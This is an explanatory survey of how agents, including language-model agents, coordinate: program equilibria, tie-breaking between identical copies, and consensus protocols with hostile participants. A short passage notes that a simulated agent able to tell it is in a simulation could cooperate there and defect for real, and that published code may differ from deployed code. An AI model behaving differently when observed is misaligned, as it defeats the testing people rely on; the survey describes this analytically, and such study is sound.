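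This is a blind search, so it can be very slow in larger groups. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that with two actions per agent, any uncoupled method needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents, even to get near an equilibrium that may be mixed. Extra memory doesn't produce a universal method for mixed equilibria. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that smooth rules with memory can be designed for a particular isolated equilibrium in which every agent randomises over all its actions, but each such rule fails in some other game.

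### Language models that learn and respond

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to agents that don't always choose the best action. Kang assumes that a language model picks one hypothesis about the other agent's strategy at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and then plans the best response to it.

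Responding to a single hypothesis is riskier than weighing them all, but the risk shrinks as the agent learns. If payoffs lie between zero and one, the expected loss is at most the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from the agent's beliefs would differ. For example, an agent that assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another has an expected loss of at most 0.18. The loss approaches zero as the probability concentrates on the true strategy, or on others that call for the same response.

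The proof shows that the play of such agents eventually stays close to some approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. Its main premises are:

- The agents see all past actions, and the game has no fixed end.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the other's true strategy.
- Play eventually reveals the true strategy, or at least which response is best.
- The game is not one in which every agent is worse off when the others can predict its action than when it randomises.

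The last premise excludes rock-paper-scissors, the chasing game and the ring of three. In the ring, if agent 1 always books the morning, agent 3 chooses the afternoon to avoid it, and agent 2 chooses the morning to avoid agent 3. Agent 1 then matches agent 2 and gets nothing, although tossing a coin would have guaranteed it an average of half a point.

Kang's result is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem because it excludes the kind of game they used, and its agents remember the whole history instead of reacting only to current play. The list of strategies also gives each agent some of the missing information about the other's payoffs, because the other's true strategy reflects them. Kang extends the proof to agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards, but these agents still need a list that includes the other's true strategy.

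In Kang's simulations, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each of five games 20 times without exchanging messages. Two of the games were the battle of the sexes and a prisoner's dilemma. In the other three, two sellers chose when to run promotions, a helper faced a recipient who could work or shirk, and a seller could pass off poor goods on a buyer. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on.

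The model chose its action in one of three ways. It acted directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the other agent's next action and responded to it, or picked a strategy for the other agent from a list. In the third case, the program simulated several replies to that strategy and chose the best. The table shows how often play in rounds 190–200 matched an equilibrium, with the range across the five games.

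| What counted as success | Act directly | Predict, then act | Pick a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| One cooperative pattern, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs learned | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| One cooperative pattern, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

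The "any equilibrium" measure is lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as success. The cooperative patterns are harder to sustain because they depend on what would happen later. In the promotion game, for example, the sellers take turns running promotions, and if one breaks the pattern, the other starts a two-round price war. An agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to pass up a profitable promotion.

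The simulations show that the method works when its premises hold, but Kang's set-up ensured that they did. The prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect the other to follow it, and the list of strategies was short and had no duplicates. The simulations also don't test whether the model can act well on its own beliefs, because the program chose the replies. A much harder test would use agents from different developers, with no shared list and no suggested pattern.

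### Two programs that run each other

Learning to predict another agent from its past actions takes many rounds, but an agent that can read the other's program can make a prediction before the first round. In a *program game*, each designer submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses an action.

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can either take one point for itself or give the other three. They get three each if both give and one each if both take. If only one takes, it gets four and the other gets nothing. A program that wants to cooperate only with cooperators might run the other's program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, the following happens:

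1. Agent 1 runs agent 2's program to see what it would do.
2. That simulated copy of agent 2 runs agent 1's program.
3. That copy of agent 1 runs agent 2's program again, and so on.

No copy ever reaches a decision, because each is waiting for the result of the next. The deadlock is inside the agents' own calculations, and faster computers would only get through more levels of copies without reaching a decision.

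The earliest remedy is for each program to read the other's text without running it. The program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If one designer submits this program, the other does best to submit it too, because that earns three points and any other program earns at most one. Several researchers discovered this independently from 1984 onwards. But in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that one extra space in either program would break the agreement. The agreement would also break if one designer wrote "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing.

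In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to what the other does and ignores how its code is written:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the other agent's program against this one and copy the result.

Two such programs still simulate each other, but each level has a probability *e* of ending the chain. The average chain therefore has 1/*e* programs, counting the first and last. With *e* = 0.05, the average is 20, and fewer than 1% of chains are longer than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both agents always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

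To see why nobody gains by submitting a different program, suppose one cooperates with probability *c* against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*, so the other program's average payoff is:

(1 − *c*) + 3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*c*].

A program that raises *c* from zero to one loses one point and gains 3(1 − *e*) points. Full cooperation is therefore best as long as *e* is below 2/3. With *e* = 0.05, a program that always defects averages 1.15 points, compared with three for one that always cooperates. A smaller *e* gives defectors less but makes the chains longer.

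With three agents, each program in this method must run two others. If *e* = 0.05, every program in the chain starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list limits how deep the simulations can go, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, which gives it a lower limit. Every branch therefore ends, though some end sooner than others.

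### Proving what the other program will do

An agent can also avoid the regress by reasoning about the other program without running it. A *proof-based* agent searches for a mathematical proof that the other agent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two such agents do cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. The theorem says that a formal system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

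Let P be the statement that both agents cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each agent's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so it can also be carried out within the formal system. By Löb's theorem, a proof of P therefore exists. Both agents find it and cooperate. There is no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so a proof-based agent defects against it.

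A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if the agents check only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters.

The two approaches are also compatible. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a proof-based agent and one that simulates its opponent with probability 1 − *e* cooperate with each other. The simulating agent either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based agent, so it cooperates if the proof-based agent does, and Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate. Agents whose designers chose different methods can therefore still cooperate, whereas the program that looks for an exact copy of itself defects against all others.

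### Readable programs and rival agreements

All these methods require the agents to have access to one another's programs. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations, but a developer can choose to reveal nothing. The published program must also be the one that runs. If a developer publishes a cooperative program and deploys a different one, the published code is no more reliable than a non-binding announcement.

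Proofs are especially hard to use with language models because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation is more practical because it only requires running the network. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" could even be prompts that a model interprets. But a simulated agent must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

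Looking for signs of cooperation in the opponent's code is easier than either method, but easier to fool. Oesterheld recalled a programming tournament from about 2014 in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thought the winner had included the words and defected anyway.

Even if agents can read one another's programs perfectly, this doesn't determine which joint action they will choose. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable in program games. Any payoffs the agents could get by randomising independently can be stable, as long as each agent gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is one point.

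For instance, agent 1's designer could submit a program that cooperates half the time if agent 2's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. Agent 2 averages 1.5 points if it accepts this deal and at most 1 if it refuses, so it should accept. Agent 1 then averages 3.5 points. This unequal outcome is just as stable as the one where each agent gets 3 points. But if both designers submit programs that insist on the larger payoff, both programs defect.

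In the two-slot game, agents that simulate each other may still have to choose between the slots. Suppose each agent books its own favourite slot with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the other's program and copies the result. Each agent's chain of simulations is about equally likely to end on either slot, and the two chains are independent, so the agents book different slots about half the time. They would always meet if both programs booked the morning slot whenever they didn't simulate, but their designers would first have to agree on the morning.

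## Breaking ties between identical agents

Two programs that simulate each other still need something to favour one slot over the other, and the problem is harder for identical agents that have to do different things. Suppose two copies of a coding agent must repair a login page and a search page, one each. Both follow the rule of taking the first job on the list and switching if the other copy has taken the same one. Both take the login page, notice the clash and switch to the search page, where they clash again. They need a *tie-breaking rule*, which makes otherwise identical agents act differently.

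### Why identical agents stay identical

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that no cleverer rule of the same kind would help. *Leader election*, a chapter of Aspnes's lecture notes on distributed computing, gives the argument. The agents run the same program, start in the same state, receive the same information, act at the same time and use no randomness, so they send the same messages and take the same action in the first round. Because they also receive the same messages, they start the second round in the same state, and the same holds for every later round. If one agent declares itself the leader, all of them do so at the same moment.

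Neither more discussion nor better reasoning solves this. If one copy concludes "the other will take the login page, so I'll take the search page", the other reasons the same way, and both take the search page. *LoopBench* (2025) tests language-model agents in a ring that try to choose different colours from their neighbours. It excludes deterministic greedy rules from its comparison because they provably fail in symmetric rings.

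The proof also requires the agents' positions to be interchangeable, as they are in a ring, where every agent has two neighbours. In a row of three, only the middle agent has two neighbours, so the rule "the agent with two neighbours leads" breaks the tie. The rule fails in a row of four because two agents have two neighbours.

When agents have to match, being identical can help. The two scheduling agents swap slots forever if each copies the other, but they settle in one step if both follow the rule "after a mismatch, book the morning". The agents don't need to differ from each other because the rule picks out a particular slot. This only works if both agents label the slots the same way. If each labels them "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", identical agents either both insist on their own favourite or both give way, and they fail to match in either case.

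### How alike copies of one model are

Language models don't exactly meet the conditions of Angluin's proof, because they usually choose their words partly at random, but copies of one model can come close. When Anthropic started 30 agents built on the same model at the same time and asked them to make a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name.

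Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software, so agents that share all three tend to act alike. In another experiment, agents managing job queues all flooded a system of limited capacity with requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models.

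*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* measures how this similarity affects pairs of agents. Two copies of a model play a single round without exchanging messages, each knowing that the other runs the same model. The 13 models tested are Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 small open-weight models. A score of 1 is the best possible joint payoff, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the pair's payoff in a symmetric equilibrium, or in the worst symmetric equilibrium if there are several.

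Copies did well in games that reward matching. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunts. But when the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. In a game with two options where each copy gets a point if their choices differ, copies that toss fair coins differ half the time, which counts as a score of 0. A score of −0.5 means that they differ only a quarter of the time, as they would if both favored the same option and each picked it about 85% of the time.

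Some models also did badly in the battle of the sexes. Gemma 4 e4B averaged −0.88, which in the two-slot game would mean meeting in about 6% of attempts, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. Two agents would do equally badly if each booked its own favourite 97% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, scored at least 0.86 when the players had to differ. Truly identical agents that choose independently differ at most half the time, because if each picks the first option with probability *q*, they differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Some difference between the copies must therefore have affected their choices. Each copy had to know which payoffs in the table were its own, and this information may have been enough to make them choose differently.

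Size didn't predict success among the open-weight models, and most of them did worse than equilibrium play in three-action games between teams. The experiment didn't include the two larger models in the team games because of the cost.

A method that helps identical agents in one kind of game can hurt them in another. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that public roles and the randomness in a model's output left copies bunched together when they had to divide up targets. It also reports that asking copies to predict one another drove them apart when they had to converge. The paper's method, which has agents reason from their shared situation, worked in both kinds of game.

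### Tossing a coin

Angluin's argument does not apply to agents that choose randomly, because two copies of the same program can then make different choices. Under DSA, if two mismatched agents in the two-slot game each switch with probability *p*, they have a 2*p*(1 − *p*) chance of matching in each round. On average, they need 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) rounds to match.

| Chance that each agent switches | Chance of a match per round | Average rounds needed | Still mismatched after ten rounds |
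|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 2.4 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | never match | 100% |

The last column never reaches zero. Aspnes explains that a random method can't guarantee success within any fixed time. A method that always succeeded within ten rounds would have to succeed even when both copies got the same coin tosses, but then they would behave like the identical agents in Angluin's proof. A group with a deadline therefore needs a fallback.

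The best probability of volunteering depends on the size of the group. If exactly one of 30 agents must take a job and each volunteers with probability 1/2, only one agent volunteers in about one round in 36 million. If each volunteers with probability 1/30, this happens in 37% of rounds, and the group needs fewer than three rounds on average.

Language models are poor at choosing at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them on versions of matching pennies, a game in which a player needs to be unpredictable. The models nearly always made the same choice, and when the prompt gave them the odds to use, they usually picked the likelier action. Extra reasoning didn't fix this. Models that could see their past choices alternated, filled quotas or stuck with one action instead of choosing independently each time. Two copies that alternate between switching and staying could keep making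 the same move each round indefinitely.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may partly explain why identical agents have trouble breaking ties. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that this training made models less random and generally easier for an opponent with a fixed strategy to exploit.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, giving the models an external source of random numbers largely solved the problem, although some models did not use it when their own prize rose. A designer can avoid both problems by having ordinary code make the random choice and carry it out. Each copy also needs its own *seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator, because copies with the same seed get the same results.

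If agents can exchange messages, they can avoid repeated tosses. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which every agent draws a string of random bits and broadcasts it. If all the strings differ, any fixed rule for ordering them gives each agent a different rank after one round of messages. The strings should be long so that duplicates are unlikely. With 30 agents and ten bits each, the chance that at least two agents draw the same string is 35%. With 30 bits each, it is less than one in a million.

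A random delay also works when one agent has to go first. Each agent waits for a random time and then acts, unless it has heard that another agent has acted. The delays must be long compared with the time a message takes. If two agents choose delays of up to ten seconds and messages take one second, there is a 19% chance that the second agent acts before it hears from the first. With 30 agents, the chance that at least one other agent acts before hearing from the first is 96%. Delays of up to ten minutes would reduce that to 5%.

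### Fixed orders and priority numbers

Unequal switching probabilities work better than equal ones. If one agent switches 90% of the time and the other 10%, they match in 82% of rounds, and if one always switches and the other never does, they match at once. But this requires a way to choose which agent gets which probability. The simplest is for the designer to give each agent a different number in advance and give precedence to the lower number. The MGM method breaks ties with a fixed order like this.

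Agents that each have a number can find the highest one without knowing the others' numbers in advance. Le Lann and Chang and Roberts describe a method for agents arranged in a ring. Each agent sends its number to the next agent and passes on any number it receives that is larger than its own. Only the highest number gets all the way back to the agent that sent it, and that agent becomes the leader. With 30 agents, this takes 30 rounds and at most 900 messages.

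Another method uses fewer messages by treating the agents' numbers as waiting times. In a group of *n* agents that start together, the agent numbered *i* waits until round *i* × *n* to announce itself, and the others drop out when they receive the announcement. Thirty agents need only 30 messages, but if their lowest number is 1,000, no agent announces itself until round 30,000.

A fixed order of precedence is predictable but unfair. If agent 1 always takes precedence in the two-slot game, it gets three points every time and agent 2 gets two. Alternating precedence gives each an average of 2.5 points, as a shared coin toss would, but doesn't require a shared source of randomness.

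### How two aircraft choose which one climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) breaks ties between aircraft on a collision course. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass safely, but if both do the same, they may still collide. Each aircraft's equipment follows these steps:

1. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how soon each will come closest. If that is too soon and the vertical gap is too small, it treats the other aircraft as a threat.
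2. It checks whether the other aircraft has already sent a choice of direction. If so, it normally chooses the opposite one.
3. If not, it calculates whether climbing or descending would leave the larger vertical gap, preferring not to cross the other's altitude.
4. It tells its own pilots what to do and sends the other aircraft a restriction. An aircraft that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending. It repeats this message every second until the danger has passed.

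The two aircraft usually detect each other at slightly different times, so the first to choose a direction decides for both. Occasionally they choose at the same moment and pick the same direction. The system then compares the addresses of their *transponders*, the radios that reply to signals from other aircraft. Each transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the higher address switches direction.

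| Stage | Aircraft with the lower address | Aircraft with the higher address |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect a threat at once | Chooses to climb | Chooses to climb |
| Their messages cross | Learns that the other is climbing | Learns that the other is climbing |
| The addresses break the tie | Keeps climbing | Switches to descending |

If both aircraft obeyed the restriction they received, both would descend, and the next messages would send both up again. The address prevents this by giving the same message a different effect on each aircraft.

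The aircraft with the lower address can also change the plan later. If the first plan stops working, for instance because one crew doesn't follow it, that aircraft can reverse both directions once, and the other has to comply. But the aircraft with the lower address isn't necessarily better placed to see that a plan has failed. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that a proposed improvement to the reversal rules could help in only half of one group of problem cases, because the aircraft with the lower address has priority. Version 7.1 of TCAS makes an exception to the address rule when two aircraft stay close together while both are climbing or both are descending.

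### Five philosophers and five forks

In the dining philosophers problem, which dates back to Edsger Dijkstra in the 1960s, identical philosophers deadlock immediately if they all reach for their left forks at the same time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave language models this problem with no tie-breaking rule, then added several rules to see which helped. The current version of their paper covers five models from 2025 and a baseline that picks legal actions at random. Its figures replace earlier ones that still circulate.

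The five philosophers in a group all run the same model. At each turn, a philosopher can grab its left fork, grab its right fork, put down what it is holding or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats and then puts them down. The default prompt warns about deadlock and asks the group to eat as much as possible and share the meals fairly, but it doesn't suggest how. An episode lasts up to 30 timesteps. It counts as a deadlock if each philosopher is holding exactly one fork, or if time runs out without enough progress.

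In simultaneous play, all five philosophers choose at once, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. In sequential play, they act one at a time, and each sees what the previous one did. They exchanged no messages in these tests.

| Model | Deadlocks in simultaneous play | Deadlocks in sequential play | Episodes of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 20 |
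| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 30 |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% | 30 |

In simultaneous play, every model deadlocked more often than random actions did. The symmetry argument would suggest this, since philosophers acting at random often reach in different directions, while copies of a model tend to reach the same way. But the samples are small. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in five of 20 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate from 11% to 47%. The range for random actions is 5% to 30%, so the true rates may not differ. Most differences between the models are also too uncertain to rank them.

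Taking turns solved the problem for three of the models, but Claude and Grok still failed because their philosophers waited too much, not because they all grabbed forks at once. In its failed episodes, Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same kind of play. In the Claude episodes that ran out of time, no philosopher ever held two forks or put one down. Taking turns doesn't help if agents keep passing when their turn comes. Avoiding deadlock doesn't guarantee much progress either, since Gemini's five philosophers averaged fewer than two meals between them per sequential episode.

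Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the simultaneous game for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Version of the game | Deadlocks | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, no messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt that gives the rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
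| Prompt to predict the neighbours' actions | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a fixed order for grabbing forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers | 10% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages made almost no difference. Each philosopher sees its neighbours' plans before acting, but they all respond at the same time, so none sees how the others have changed their plans. Three rounds let them react to one another's revised plans and take different roles, and they then did what they had said they would do 76% of the time. Angluin's proof implies that extra rounds wouldn't help perfectly identical agents, so the philosophers must have relied on some difference, such as their names or the randomness in the model's output. Showing Gemini the last three or five timesteps instead of adding discussion left the deadlock rate at 85–90%, and combining a three-step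 memory with one round of messages gave 80%.

In the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers pick up their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore both reach first for the fork between them. The one that fails to get it holds nothing while waiting, so the philosophers can never all hold one fork each. This order produced the most meals of any version with five philosophers, but it also led to the least equal distribution of meals in the study.

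When philosophers are instructed to wait sometimes, the model has to produce the random delay itself. This worked although models are bad at following exact odds, presumably because any variation between the copies is enough here. However, the group ate fewer than half as many meals as it did with the fixed order. The prompt to predict the neighbours includes an instruction to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once. Perfectly identical philosophers would all wait, so this prompt too must have relied on small differences between them.

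The improvement with ten philosophers is partly due to the test's definition of deadlock, which requires every fork to be in use and nobody to be able to eat. This is less likely with ten forks, even if some philosophers are stuck. Llama's deadlock rate also fell, from 77% to 17%, and the random baseline's fell to zero.

These tests show that a short instruction can make a large difference, but they don't show how reliable each fix is. Most used 20 episodes, and a method that never deadlocks in 20 episodes could still have a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. The tests of prompts, memory and longer discussions used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different models had very different deadlock rates under the same rules, and taking turns worked for some but not for others, so the results only partly support Hasan and BusiReddyGari's conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines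 whether a group deadlocks.

### Which tie-breaking rule to use

The right rule depends mainly on what the agents can tell one another and on whether anyone can prepare them in advance.

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must match and describe the options in the same way | Name the option to choose, such as the morning | Fails if each thinks in terms of its own favourite |
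| One designer starts all the agents | Give each a different number or role | Favours the same agents unless the order rotates |
| Agents have no numbers but can exchange messages | Each draws a long random number, and the highest wins | Needs a message from every agent |
| Agents can see one another's actions but can't exchange messages | Switch with a fixed probability | Has no guaranteed finishing time |
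| One agent must go first and messages arrive quickly | Wait for a random time | Clashes if the delays are too short |
| Each agent needs several shared resources | Fix the order in which agents take them | May give some agents much less than others |

A designer can also combine chance with a fixed order. Each agent draws a random number and puts it in front of its permanent number, and the agent with the highest combined number wins. The random part gives every agent a nearly equal chance, and the permanent part breaks any tie between the random parts.

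## Choosing rules for reaching and closing an agreement

Tie-breaking rules decide which agent does what, but agents that must all choose the same option also need to know when they have all chosen it. Otherwise, agent 2 might book a room for the afternoon because it believes both agents have accepted that time, while agent 1 is still considering the morning. A *coordination protocol* prevents this by setting who speaks, who moves, what is binding and when the exchange ends.

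A protocol for reaching agreement should guarantee both safety and termination. *Safety* means that no two agents decide on different options and no agent decides on an option that the rules exclude. *Termination* means that every working agent eventually decides. Either is easy to guarantee alone, because agents that never decide can't contradict one another and agents that immediately book their favourite slots always finish. Guaranteeing both is hard when an agent may fail.

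### One silent agent

Suppose three scheduling agents choose a slot by majority. Agent 1 votes for the morning and agent 2 for the afternoon, but agent 3's vote hasn't reached them. If agent 3 has crashed, they might wait forever. They could instead go ahead without its vote and count a tie as a win for the morning. But if agent 3 is only slow, it may have voted for the afternoon, seen agent 2's matching vote and already booked that slot.

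In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol without randomness avoids this dilemma. If even one agent may stop without warning, every such protocol that is safe has a possible run in which nobody ever decides. This holds even if no agent lies and every message eventually arrives intact. The proof assumes that messages can take any length of time and that agents have no clocks, so they can't distinguish a stopped agent from a slow one. It also excludes protocols that can only produce one answer, such as "always choose the morning".

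The proof, like the later one by Jaggard and colleagues, shows that the outcome can stay open forever. It first shows that the outcome is open at the start for some set of preferences. Otherwise, we could start with preferences that lead to the morning and change them one agent at a time to preferences that lead to the afternoon. At some point, changing one agent's preference would flip the outcome. But if that agent stopped before sending anything, the others could not tell the two cases apart and would have to decide the same way in both.

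The next step is to show that any message can be delayed so that the outcome is still open when it arrives. If this were false, then at some point, delivering the message before or after another event would lead to opposite outcomes. But if the two events involve different agents, their order makes no difference. If they involve the same agent, that agent could stop, and the others would have to decide without knowing the order. The outcomes can't be opposite in either case. A schedule can therefore deliver every message and give every agent endless turns without ever producing a decision. No agent stops in this schedule, but the proof relies on the possibility that one could.

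Database designers already knew this problem in practice. Fischer and colleagues note that the protocols then in use for recording a transaction on several machines all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow machine could hold up all the others. Their theorem shows that every such protocol has one unless the designer changes the assumptions.

### Time limits and coin tosses

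*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways to avoid the impossibility result: randomness, assumptions about timing, failure detectors, and stronger ways of synchronising the agents. Time limits are the most familiar, but a badly chosen one can break safety. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) considers a protocol that treats any agent as faulty if its message is late. If the limit is too short, every agent may soon count as faulty, and the protocol has no guarantees about what faulty agents decide.

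Their protocol is safe however late messages arrive, and it terminates once messages have arrived within some time limit for long enough. An agent decides on an option only after enough others have confirmed that they have switched to it.

With five agents, of which up to two may crash, three confirmations are enough. Suppose three agents have confirmed the morning. A later proposal for the afternoon also needs three agents that are free to accept it, but any two groups of three out of five share at least one agent, so the afternoon can't win. If messages are slow, the attempt fails and an agent tries again, which delays agreement but doesn't cause a contradiction. The full protocol also frees agents from confirmations that newer attempts have overtaken.

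Randomness works even without clocks. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave a protocol that reaches agreement with probability one as long as more than half of the agents keep running. With five agents, of which up to two may stop, each agent does the following in every round:

1. It sends its current slot to everyone and waits until it has three such messages, counting its own.
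2. If all three name the same slot, it sends everyone a proposal for that slot. Otherwise it sends a blank.
3. It waits for three of these second messages. If all three propose a slot, it decides on that slot. If only one or two do, it adopts the slot for the next round. If none do, it tosses a coin to choose its next slot.

The agents can't propose both slots in the same round, because a slot can be proposed only if three of the five agents have named it. If one agent receives three proposals for a slot and decides on it, the three messages any other agent receives include at least one of those proposals. The others therefore adopt the same slot and decide on it in the next round.

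If all five agents toss coins, the coins match one time in 16, and the agents decide in the next round. With 21 agents, all the coins match about once in a million rounds. Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds can be exponential, but it stays constant if the number of agents that may fail is at most about the square root of the group's size.

Both methods need more than half of the agents to keep working. If half were enough, a network fault that split the group evenly might lead each half to assume the other had crashed and make its own decision. Agents that may lie, called *Byzantine* in distributed computing, are harder to tolerate than agents that may crash. To handle them, the protocols of Dwork and colleagues need more than two thirds of the group to be honest.

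### Language models that fail to agree on a number

Language-model agents can fail to agree even when no theorem rules out agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

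In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. All messages arrived on time, so the impossibility result didn't apply. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models.

With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed runs timed out, and agents rarely stopped on an invalid result.

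Agents did worse when warned about possible attackers, even when there were none. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. Without the warning, it also reached agreement in about half the time. But the agents that weren't warned were also told that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another, which may account for part of the gap.

Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The hostile agents could say anything, but they had to send the same message to everyone. Even one made success collapse. The hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and seldom produced a false one.

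The prompts included instructions to look at what most others were proposing and to help the group converge, but no rule for doing so. With honest agents, the rule "adopt the lowest number anyone has proposed, then vote to stop" would have produced valid agreement by the second round. In this experiment, therefore, these two models couldn't reliably invent a protocol during the exchange. Larger models may be able to, and a designer can give a rule to models of any size.

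### Filtering out extreme proposals

The lowest-number rule fails if one agent is hostile, because that agent can keep proposing lower numbers. A classical filter deals with this by ignoring the extremes. In June 2026 Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, applied it to agents running Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. Suppose the group must withstand up to *B* hostile agents. Before each round, ordinary code takes these steps for every honest agent:

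1. It collects the numbers the agents proposed in the previous round.
2. It sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It deletes the *B* lowest and the *B* highest.
4. It passes the remaining numbers to the language model, which proposes its next number.

For example, suppose two of seven agents are hostile and the proposals are 2, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 49. The filter deletes 2, 18, 24 and 49 and leaves 20, 21 and 23. This removes two proposals from honest agents along with the hostile ones, but it does little harm because the remaining proposals are close together.

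A hostile number can survive the filter only if it lies within the range of the honest numbers. If it survives, the code has deleted *B* numbers at or below it. At most *B* − 1 of those are hostile, because the surviving number is one of the *B* hostile ones, so at least one honest number is no higher than the survivor. By the same argument, at least one is no lower.

In the main experiment, 15 honest agents and a growing number of hostile ones could all see one another's proposals. In classical theory, a suitable protocol can guarantee agreement in this group with up to seven hostile agents. The models agreed in nearly every run with the filter, but without it they often failed to agree even when far fewer than seven agents were hostile.

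Anand and Pappas also tested what happens when the designer doesn't know how many agents are hostile. The filter in this test always removed six numbers from each end.

| Hostile agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when every agent was honest, probably because removing twelve of about fifteen numbers leaves the models very little to disagree about. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%. Without the filter, the agents failed in every run that included six hostile agents, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

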